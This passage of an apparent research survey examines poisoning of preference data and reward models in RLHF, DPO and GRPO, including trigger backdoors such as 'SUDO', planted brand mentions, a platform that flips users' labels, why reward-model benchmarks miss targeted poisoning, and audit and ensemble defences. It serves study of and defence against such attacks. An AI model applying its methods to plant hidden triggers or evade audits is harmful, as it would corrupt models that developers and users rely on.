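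Selecting the best comparisons to poison takes more knowledge than a typical annotator has. The attacker needs the dataset, and also a model similar to the developer's, because the best comparisons vary from one model to another. The top 0.5 percent for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22 percent, while those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either.

Dutta and colleagues found only a small difference between PPO and DPO. Their policies probably gave harmful answers often enough for PPO to find them, so DPO's main advantage would have mattered less.

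### DPO's results vary too

Fu and colleagues tested the same attack on 21 models, keeping the SFT data clean. They poisoned 3 percent of HH-RLHF by adding "What do you think?" to the prompt and working a name such as Tesla or Starbucks into the preferred answer. The success rate, averaged over four targets, ranged from under 1 percent for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 percent for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others.

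The starting rate explains very little here. The table shows how often clean versions of three models named the target in 8,552 answers, and by how many percentage points mentions rose when the prompt contained the trigger. The last column is for an attack that put the poison in the SFT data instead.

| Model and target | Clean answers with the name | Increase, poisoned DPO | Increase, poisoned SFT |
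|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Trump | 30 | 1.3 | 86.3 |
| Phi-2, Starbucks | 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3-8b, Trump | 36 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3-8b, Starbucks | 1 | 14.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Trump | 33 | 82.9 | 97.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Starbucks | 0 | 97.5 | 98.4 |

Qwen-1.5-14b never mentioned Starbucks before the attack and almost always did afterward. Phi-2 mentioned Trump 30 times beforehand and barely changed under DPO. We would expect this if a low starting rate mainly hinders methods that learn from sampled answers, but that doesn't explain the large differences between models.

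The wording of the trigger also mattered. When the target was Tesla, the attack on Llama-3-8b had a success rate of 6 percent with "What do you think?", 7 percent with "please" and 97 percent with "SUDO". Ordinary words already appear in unpoisoned comparisons, which train the model to respond to them normally. Rando and Tramèr found that the choice of trigger made little difference to the reward model, but they compared only conspicuous strings. The 2026 experiments used an ordinary sentence as the trigger, which may be one more reason why poisoning only the comparisons failed there.

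Small changes in the poison rate can also make an attack seem to appear suddenly. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, Fu and colleagues fitted this formula to poison rates of up to 5 percent:

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

In this formula, f is the share of triggered answers that name Tesla and r is the poison rate. The formula gives a share of 0.25 percent at a poison rate of 1 percent, 4.5 percent at 3 percent and 79 percent at 5 percent. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the share by about 4.2. A study that stopped at 3 percent might report that the model is robust, and one that went to 5 percent might report a serious vulnerability, even though both measured the same curve. The formula must fail at higher rates because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

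### When a model learns the preference but not the behavior

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a case in which DPO learned nearly everything the attacker put in the comparisons, yet the attack mostly failed. The researchers started with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both after supervised fine-tuning on clean data, and poisoned 10 percent of the HH-RLHF comparisons. Each poisoned pair had a prompt about AI, a preferred answer that expressed a negative view of AI, and a rejected answer that gave similar information without the negative view.

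| | Pythia, before | Pythia, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the planted answer is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts that get a negative answer | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

The numbers can differ this much because DPO rewards a gap between two probabilities. Suppose a model gives the planted answer a probability of one in a million and the neutral answer one in a thousand. Training could lower the neutral answer to one in ten million and leave the planted one unchanged. The model would then favor the planted answer over the neutral one by ten to one but would still almost never write it. The probability taken from the neutral answer could go to other neutral answers that aren't in the dataset.

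The researchers suggest this as a possible cause. Another is that the models learned the preference only for the training prompts. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because it measured preferences on the training pairs and behavior on different prompts. It also included only one run per model.

A developer can't judge a DPO attack only by whether the model ranks the planted answers higher. The rankings of the "SUDO" reward models also predicted the policy's behavior poorly.

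### GRPO is only as safe as its reward

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they assumed it uses a rule-based reward. When GRPO runs on a learned reward model instead, as it did in the image attacks, poisoned comparisons can reach the policy.

A rule-based reward blocks that route, but an attacker can still poison the SFT data. Clean PPO and DPO removed the SFT backdoor by training the model on harmless answers to harmful requests. Rewarding correct math or working code doesn't train the model on such answers, so there is less reason to expect GRPO with such a reward to remove the backdoor.

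## What happens when many models are trained with the same reward model?

In most of the experiments so far, one group trained a reward model and then trained its own policy against it. Many developers instead download a reward model that someone else published. A fault in a popular reward model could therefore reach policies whose developers never saw the comparisons used to train it. How much of the fault each policy picks up depends partly on how its developer uses the scores.

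### Four uses for the same scores

The most direct way to use a reward model is as the reward in reinforcement learning. Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, for example, took its RLHF rewards from one of the eight open reward models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents. Those models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks, which makes it an obvious choice. Nvidia reports in *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward-HF* that it used its own reward model to tune Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO.

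There are also reward models for image generators. In *ImageReward*, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one on 137,000 expert comparisons and published it with a method for tuning image generators directly against it. The HPSv3++ Team (2026) offers a newer reward model with one setting for ranking images and another for rewarding a generator during reinforcement learning.

A reward model can also label comparisons for DPO. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, then uses the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. A corrupted reward model therefore puts poison directly into these comparisons. ArmoRM, a well-known open reward model, may have labeled the DPO comparisons for a fine-tuned Llama model listed in Featherless' *simonycl/llama-3.1-8b-instruct-armorm-iter1*. The model's name includes "armorm" and its training dataset's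 name ends in "rm_annotate", but these names don't prove that ArmoRM labeled the data.

Filtering SFT data is similar, except that the developer keeps only the answer the reward model scores highest and trains the policy to imitate it. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this in their brand attacks, with a reward model they had poisoned themselves. A developer could use a downloaded reward model in the same way.

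Finally, a reward model can be used after training to pick which of several outputs the user sees. CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel*, a component of an open framework for building AI agents, downloads a Skywork model and scores messages with it. Ma and colleagues' *HPSv3* refines an image over several steps, using its scorer to select the best version at each step. PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), could rank images in the same way. It was trained on choices made by users of a web app, so a dishonest user could have mislabeled comparisons. But the app generated the images, so it would have been harder to insert altered ones, as the BadReward attack requires.

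A trigger is more likely to affect outputs when the reward model ranks answers for users than when it is used for training. If a fault appears only when the prompt contains "SUDO", training a policy or building a dataset with ordinary prompts won't activate it, but a user can type the word. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. If the trigger makes harmful answers score highest, an attacker who types it would get one about 15 percent of the time.

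That problem would end as soon as the developer replaced the ranker, because ranking doesn't change the policy. After reinforcement learning, the planted behavior is in the policy's weights, and replacing the reward model doesn't remove it. If the reward model was used to label or filter data, the behavior is in a dataset too, and other people may already have copies.

### A dataset that outlasts the reward model

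Suppose that 2 percent of a policy's answers contain some planted content, and that a corrupted reward model always ranks those answers first. A developer samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. The chance that at least one of the five contains the content is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent, so the content ends up in 9.6 percent of the dataset.

With 50,000 prompts, that makes about 4,800 planted examples, compared with 1,000 if the content had not affected the reward model's scores. Even if the reward model ranked the content first on only three-quarters of the prompts where it was available, the share would be 7.2 percent, or about 3,600 examples.

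The imbalance is greater if the developer uses the same answers to build comparisons for DPO. The planted content is in the chosen answer 4,800 times, but it is in the rejected answer only if all five candidates contain it, which will almost certainly never happen. If the reward model's scores didn't depend on the planted content, it would be in the chosen answer about 1,000 times and in the rejected answer about as often, so there would be no preference to learn. The corrupted reward model has in effect poisoned nearly a tenth of the new comparisons, a larger share than most of the attacks described so far needed. Another reward model trained on these comparisons will probably learn the same preference.

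The dataset stays corrupted even after someone discovers the fault. A clean reward model could choose again from the original five answers, but only if the developer had stored the four rejected ones. It could also score the remaining answers, but there is no reason to expect it to give the planted ones low scores unless their content is bad in itself, so the developer would have to know what to search for. People who downloaded the dataset may not know they are affected. The "rm_annotate" label in the Llama example suggests that a reward model did the scoring, but it doesn't identify which one.

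If the policy learned to imitate the filtered answers perfectly, 9.6 percent of its answers would contain the content. Sampling from that policy and filtering again with the same reward model would raise the share to 40 percent.

### Reward models with common ancestors

A new reward model may not be independent of the one it replaces. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, such as truthfulness and code style, and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Its developers started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, another open reward model, according to Wang, Xiong and colleagues in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*. ArmoRM scores 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while its parent scores 83.6, so the additional training clearly changed it. The scores don't show whether that training would also have erased a preference planted in the parent.

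Reward models also share training data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, along with models trained on it, and reports that the data improved many other top-ranked reward models. Skywork later removed 4,957 of the comparisons, about 6 percent, because they overlapped heavily with RewardBench's test prompts. They came from another public dataset, magpie-ultra-v0.1. Nothing suggests malice, but someone who poisoned that dataset could have added enough corrupted comparisons to the collection for a sizable attack.

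Download counts give only a rough idea of how far such a problem could spread. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* shows 62,006 downloads in one month. RLHFlow's page lists ArmoRM with a figure of 13.5k, and Nvidia's lists four of its reward models with figures between 133 and 962. Neither page labels these numbers, but they are presumably downloads. ImageReward's page shows zero, which is probably a counting error, since the model has its own software package. Download counts also don't show how many policies were trained, because one person might train ten from a single copy while another might only run a benchmark.

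The download count on the original page also excludes copies that other accounts have uploaded. On Hugging Face, one copy of PickScore had 323 downloads in a month, and *aromarm clone*, a copy of ArmoRM, had 11. If the original developers fixed a fault in their model, these copies would still have it.

### Leanings that nobody planted

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the other half asked for the worst thing. The words came from lists psychologists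 use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency (including freedom and success) and communion (including love and family).

When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The averages of the two groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups followed normal distributions, a difference of 0.4 would mean that a random value from the higher group beat one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, which is noticeable but leaves a lot of overlap. The difference was easier to see among the ten highest-scoring words, which included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based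 models.

The ten reward models aren't all independent, though. Skywork made three of them, including versions of one model from before and after the data correction, and another developer made three more. Christian and colleagues got stronger evidence by training their own reward models with the same comparisons and settings, starting from either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B. With Skywork's corrected collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

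Training on more data reduced the differences. About 100,000 comparisons from a different collection removed most of the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

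Christian and colleagues traced the pattern to the language models, which gave agency and communion words different probabilities before reward training, and even before instruction tuning. They expect the pattern to affect policies too, but they did not train any. They also used one-word answers, which are very different from the paragraphs that reward models normally score.

A simple calculation shows how the leaning could grow if it did carry over. Suppose a reward model's score includes c · log π_base(y|x), a small bonus for answers that its base model finds probable, and suppose the developer trains a policy that starts from the same base. With all other scores equal, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

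π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + c/β)

When c and β are both 0.1, this squares the original probabilities. A 60–40 preference for "love" over "freedom" would become 69–31, even if no comparisons were poisoned. Averaging the scores of several reward models with the same base would not remove the bonus they share.

### A platform that flips its users' labels

An attacker could also corrupt many reward models separately by tampering with the software that trains them. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical training platform that uses a classifier to search each user's uploaded comparisons for a topic the attacker cares about. If the classifier finds enough comparisons on that topic, the platform swaps their chosen and rejected answers before training the reward model. Users working on anything else get normal results, so the platform seems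 trustworthy.

In the test, the user wanted to make a language model less hateful. Entezami and Naseh put together 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which their classifier had flagged as containing hate speech. They flipped the labels on between a quarter and all of the hate-speech comparisons. The table shows how accurately two small reward models ranked ordinary test comparisons afterward.

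| Hate-speech labels flipped | Share of all labels | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 387 | 6.3% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 774 | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 1,161 | 18.8% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 1,548 | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Even flipping every hate-speech label lowered the GPT-2 reward model's accuracy by only about three points. But these accuracies cover all topics together, so they don't measure how badly either model misjudged hate speech.

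Entezami and Naseh also found that the poisoned reward models scored a set of texts related to hate speech higher than the clean models did, and they infer that the poisoned models encourage such texts. This is weak evidence because the scores of separately trained reward models have no common zero point.

The tests on trained policies avoid this problem because a single clean reward model scored all the answers. Entezami and Naseh used PPO to train three sizes of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, against each DistilBERT reward model, then repeated the experiment with the GPT-2 reward models. Policies trained with corrupted rewards generally scored lower than those trained with clean rewards, and scores shifted visibly even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the hate-speech labels. The pattern of the shift varied between policies. With the DistilBERT rewards, the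 largest policy's scores moved toward zero, which Entezami and Naseh interpreted as a drop in quality.

These results are score distributions, not counts of hateful answers, so it's hard to say how harmful the policies became. The clean judge was also right on only about two-thirds of comparisons. And the platform had unusually many labels to flip, because a quarter of the user's dataset concerned the attacker's topic.

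### Does the same fault reach every policy?

Multiplying the damage in one experiment by the number of people who download a reward model could give a badly wrong estimate of the total damage, and the best-policy formula shows why. Suppose a corrupted reward model adds 1 point to one kind of answer, all other scores are equal, and three developers train against it.

| Starting share of favored answers | β | Final share |
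|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 1.5% |

All three policies give the favored answer more often than before, but only the first developer is likely to notice. A fourth developer, whose prompts never call for that kind of answer, might see no change. Developers also differ in how much of their training uses a learned reward.

Several groups have trained more than one policy against the same poisoned or biased reward model, though usually only two or three. Entezami and Naseh trained three policies from one model family with the same prompts and a β of 0.05, so their experiment mainly tests the effect of size. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor transferred to policies of both sizes they tried. The biased reward model of Hahm and colleagues had a much larger effect on a Qwen policy than on a Llama one. In the BadReward experiments, only one of the two image generators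 learned to produce the anime cats.

Most of these policies picked up some of the fault, so the concern about shared reward models is justified. But how much they picked up varies too widely to predict the effect on one developer's policy from the effect on another's. A better test would keep one poisoned reward model fixed and change the starting policy, the prompts and β one at a time.

Researchers made all the poisoned reward models in these studies themselves, and none of the studies reports finding one in public use. The studies weren't designed to look for one, so they provide little evidence about whether any exist. Ordinary security scanning also provides little evidence. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged for problems such as files that can run malicious code. Open-source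 projects referred to 3,757 of them despite the public warnings, and developers had fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones. Nguyen and colleagues found no checks on a model's origin in the recurring patterns of code that used these models.

A public warning about a corrupted reward model might therefore not stop people from using it. The scanners would also be unlikely to raise a warning, because they check a model's files, code and architecture for faults. A reward model trained on flipped labels can have the same architecture and file format as a clean one and differ only in its weights. To find the fault, someone has to test which answers it scores higher.

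## Why do reward-model benchmarks miss targeted poisoning?

Developers usually test a reward model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, each with better and worse answers. The result is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scores the better answers above the worse ones. That percentage is an average over many subjects, so a fault confined to one of them barely changes it.

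### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25 percent. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, and the final score is the unweighted average over these six groups. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the paper, 84.1, and the model from the same family used in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe scored 78.4.

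*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made the wrong answers harder to spot. For most of its 1,327 prompts, the same language model wrote both answers, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing a stronger model's writing. Each answer comes in three versions (short, long, and long with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Guessing would get 50 percent right. A leading Skywork reward model of the time averaged 70.1 percent, but only 46.6 percent when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

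Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part uses votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and the other uses right and wrong answers to existing tests in subjects such as math and programming. To learn which of their 12 metrics mattered, they ran RLHF with reward models and had people compare the resulting chatbots. Malik and colleagues later tested 17 reward models on PPE, and none scored above 64 percent on the votes or 65 percent on the tests.

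Across those 17 models, scores on the three benchmarks correlated at 0.89 or higher. A reward model that scores well on one will probably score well on the others, so a second benchmark adds little evidence of safety.

### How a total failure disappears in the average

The "SUDO" experiments used a test set of about 2,200 comparisons. Suppose 10 of them concern an attacker's target. If a reward model went from ranking all 10 correctly to ranking all 10 wrongly, its accuracy would fall by 10/2,200, or 0.45 percentage points. At an accuracy of 74 percent, the margin of sampling error is four times as large:

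1.96 · √(0.74 · 0.26 / 2,200) = 1.8 points

This margin describes how much the result would vary with a different sample of test comparisons. A developer can avoid that variation by running a clean and a poisoned reward model on the same comparisons, but models from two training runs never agree on everything. If they disagree on 5 percent of the comparisons, or 110, chance alone typically produces a net difference of about 10. Someone who downloads a poisoned reward model also usually has no clean version to compare it with.

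In RewardBench 2, the effect of new failures on the final score depends on the category of the prompts. Ten new failures among the 450 safety prompts would lower the score by 0.37 points, while ten among the 160 prompts with precise instructions would lower it by 1.04 points.

Some planted preferences don't lower benchmark accuracy. A bonus for mentioning a brand can change a ranking only if one answer mentions the brand and the other doesn't, and it helps when the right answer mentions it. Likewise, a planted preference for length raises accuracy when the right answer is longer and lowers it when the wrong answer is longer. RM-Bench reports these two cases separately, so a length bias could show up in its results even if average accuracy stayed the same.

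A trigger that never occurs in a benchmark doesn't affect the score, even if it completely reverses the reward model's rankings elsewhere. A trigger that is an ordinary phrase isn't much easier to catch. If users type it in one prompt in 10,000, it has only a 17 percent chance of appearing in a benchmark of 1,865 similar prompts.

The published attacks fit this arithmetic. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons before and after poisoning, in percent.

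| Attack | Poison rate | Before | After | Effect of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | 10% | 92.7 | 92.5 | Attack succeeds on 97.2% of triggered reviews |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | 5% | 73.1 | 74.4 | Accuracy with "SUDO" falls from 73.3 to 28.2 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 4.6% | about 72 | unchanged | Planted praise beats the preferred answer 95.2% of the time, up from 30.5% |
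| RankPoison | 5% | 69.9 | 69.0 | Longer answer wins 50.2% of the time, up from 41.5% |

The platform attack by Entezami and Naseh was easier to detect. It lowered one reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, but only after flipping a quarter of all the labels. Benchmarks can detect sabotage on that scale. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three reward models on flipped preferences, and these scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2.

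A developer who looked at the ten affected comparisons in the example separately from the rest would have overwhelming evidence that the errors were not due to chance, but would first have to know which ten belong together. A reward model that is right 74 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten wrong about once in 700,000 tries.

### Does a high score predict a good policy?

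Even without an attacker, benchmark accuracy is an uneven guide to the policy that comes out of training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B after flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. Every model took a turn as the "true" reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it. They then optimized policies against all ten and calculated how much of the possible improvement a copy delivered:

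(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is a policy's average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the copy, and π* is the policy trained on the true reward. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Testing by subject did not always help. Accuracy on math prompts correlated with the outcome in math at 0.61 for best-of-N but only 0.15 for PPO.

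The random flips made this a favorable test for accuracy as a measure, because they spread the errors over every subject. With targeted flips, two reward models could have the same accuracy but differ on the one subject that matters to the attacker.

Malik and colleagues found a wider gap between the two methods. Over 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose average on a set of standard tests was 54.1. Four of the 17 show the pattern. (The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

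| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, trained too aggressively | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower helped nearly as much as the most effective one. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models, since PPO worked well when they did. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading its weights. That would also protect against tampered weights, but not against poisoned comparisons in the recipe's training data.

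*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the weak link. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO and similar methods also respond to their size. Dividing every score by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged, but under the KL-penalized objective it has the same effect on the best policy as raising β tenfold.

Their theory concerns reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

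(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. In an extreme case, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, provided that the inaccurate one scores a good answer much higher than everything else.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using ArmoRM as the true reward. One was ArmoRM with the differences between its scores shrunk and their order preserved. It was 100 percent accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked the policy's own answers correctly only 59 to 66 percent of the time. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass over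 the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow. Training longer with an inaccurate reward model could also make the policy worse again.

A planted bonus widens the score differences between responses wherever the policy sometimes produces the favored content. The policy may therefore quickly learn to produce that content more often, even though the reward model's benchmark score stays the same.

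A benchmark's answers also stay fixed while the policy's answers change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that predicting preferences well on the benchmark's answers does not guarantee doing so on the policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a toy problem in which a reward model's accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point.

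Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent of these experiments, and their results are the least encouraging for benchmarks. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They tried not counting a ranking mistake when all the wrong answers scored below the policy's average, because training rarely makes such answers more common. This usually improved the correlation but didn't bring it above 0.4.

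Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy, that errors on very improbable answers hardly affect training. This is consistent with the failure of the image generator to learn to draw anime cats. But the probability below which errors are this harmless shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The result also doesn't apply once poisoned SFT examples have made the planted answer common.

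### Tests with paired answers

An auditor who suspects a particular preference can test for it directly by changing only one thing in an answer. To test for a brand preference, the auditor swaps Coca-Cola for Pepsi in the same sentence. For sentiment, the auditor writes praise and criticism of the same product at about the same length. For length, the auditor compares a short and a padded version with the same content, ideally using the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues recommend.

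An example from RM-Bench shows how much a single pair of answers can reveal. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, enough to beat the correct one.

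Paired tests need few examples because nearly everything that affects the score, apart from the detail being tested, cancels out. In 100 pairs of responses that differ only in brand name, a reward model with no brand preference would favor the Coca-Cola version about 50 times, and rarely fewer than 40 or more than 60.

The right baseline isn't always 50. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers written by their own base model, and the Llama- and Gemma-based models that Christian and colleagues studied favored different values without any poisoning. A reward model might prefer Coca-Cola because its pretraining data was more favorable to it. Running the same pairs on unrelated reward models would show whether the preference is unusual, but not who introduced it.

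RewardBench 2 comes close to this kind of test with a group of 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit on these questions if its scores for the right answers differ less from each other than from its scores for the wrong answers. A planted preference for one of several equally good products could lower the model's result, but only if the group included a question about that kind of product.

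### Tests with inserted phrases

To look for a trigger, the auditor changes the prompt and keeps the answers. If t is the inserted phrase, the quantity to measure is the change in the score difference between two answers:

[r(x + t, y1) − r(x + t, y2)] − [r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)]

Ordinary reward models react little to changes in the prompt. Shen and colleagues paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as questions about the primary colors in subtractive and in additive color models. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose the right answer for the prompt 53.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. People chose it 82.8 percent of the time. This weakness may help an auditor, since a phrase that reverses the rankings should stand out.

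Poisoning is easy to test for if the tester knows the trigger phrase, but finding that phrase is hard. On 20 harmful prompts, the poisoned 7B reward model from the "SUDO" experiments would rank about 15 pairs correctly without the trigger and 6 with it. Trying 100,000 single words on 50 comparisons each requires 10 million scores. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model through RewardBench 2, which has roughly 7,500 answers. At that speed, the single-word search would take about a week, and trying every two-word phrase would take about 2,000 years.

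An auditor could search more cleverly, but a trigger can also be a whole sentence or, as in the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, an angry tone.

### Searching for the highest scores

Another approach is to find the responses that the reward model scores highest, without guessing in advance what they are. Christian and colleagues found the biases of the Llama- and Gemma-based models using exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer. This method might reveal a planted brand if the prompt asked for the best soft drink, but it might miss the brand if the reward model had learned to score it highly only in full paragraphs.

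Christian and colleagues also developed a version for comparing two language models, which could be a policy before and after training. If a word's probability goes from p to q, they score the change as

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps meaningless fragments from dominating the list. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 1 percent gets a score of 0.013. A meaningless fragment that rises from one in a trillion to one in 100 million has a much larger log ratio but scores only 0.00000005. In a test, Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned to favor ten words related to authority, and this measure recovered those words better than the alternatives tried. However, the test used a language model, not a reward model.

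There are far too many possible longer answers to score them all, but the auditor can sample answers from a policy and study the winners, meaning the answer to each prompt that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a brand appears in 1 percent of a policy's answers, and the auditor draws 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If mentioning the brand doesn't affect the score, about 10 of the 1,000 winners will mention it. If the reward model always ranks answers that mention the brand first, about 150 will. Ranking words by how much more common they are among winners than among losers would then put the brand near the top, even if the auditor had never thought of it.

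This search finds only content the policy already produces. It also depends on the prompts, so a backdoor will stay hidden unless one of them contains the trigger.

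## Can several reward models together outvote or expose the poison?

A developer who doesn't trust a single reward model can train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Clean members of the ensemble might outvote a corrupted one, or their disagreement with it might show the developer where to look. Both defenses require some members that haven't learned the planted preference, but members usually all train on the same comparisons.

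### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. Other rules take the median or the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses mean − s, where s is the standard deviation of the members' scores for one answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses mean − λs², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A developer can also average the members' weights, which gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member.

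Suppose five members agree on every answer, except that one of them adds 5 points whenever an answer mentions the earplug brand. The five bonuses are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 1 and s is 2. The table shows how much each rule changes the combined score of such an answer. It also covers the cases where one member subtracts 5 points, as an attacker might want for a rival brand, and where all five add 5.

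| Rule | One member adds 5 | One member subtracts 5 | All five add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Mean − s | −1 | −3 | 5 |
| Mean − 0.5s² | −1 | −3 | 5 |

The mean dilutes the bonus to 1 point, but at β = 0.2 that still multiplies the odds of the favored answers by 148. The median filters out one or even two corrupted members out of five. The two penalty rules give the brand a lower score than clean members would have given it. They also make it easy for an attacker to suppress content, because a single dissenting member lowers that content's score by 3 points.

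The table has no row for averaged weights because the result depends on the network. For linear reward models, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the members' scores, so the bonus would be 1.

### How one member can veto a good answer

The table assumes that the members' scores share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set. A corrupted member that adds 5 to answers with the brand fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that subtracts 5 from all other answers. When the ensemble uses the minimum score, the first gives the brand no advantage and the second gives it the full 5 points.

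Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians and minimums mean nothing if each member has its own zero point for each prompt. Their remedy is an extra term in the loss, proportional to

(r(x, y_chosen) + r(x, y_rejected))²

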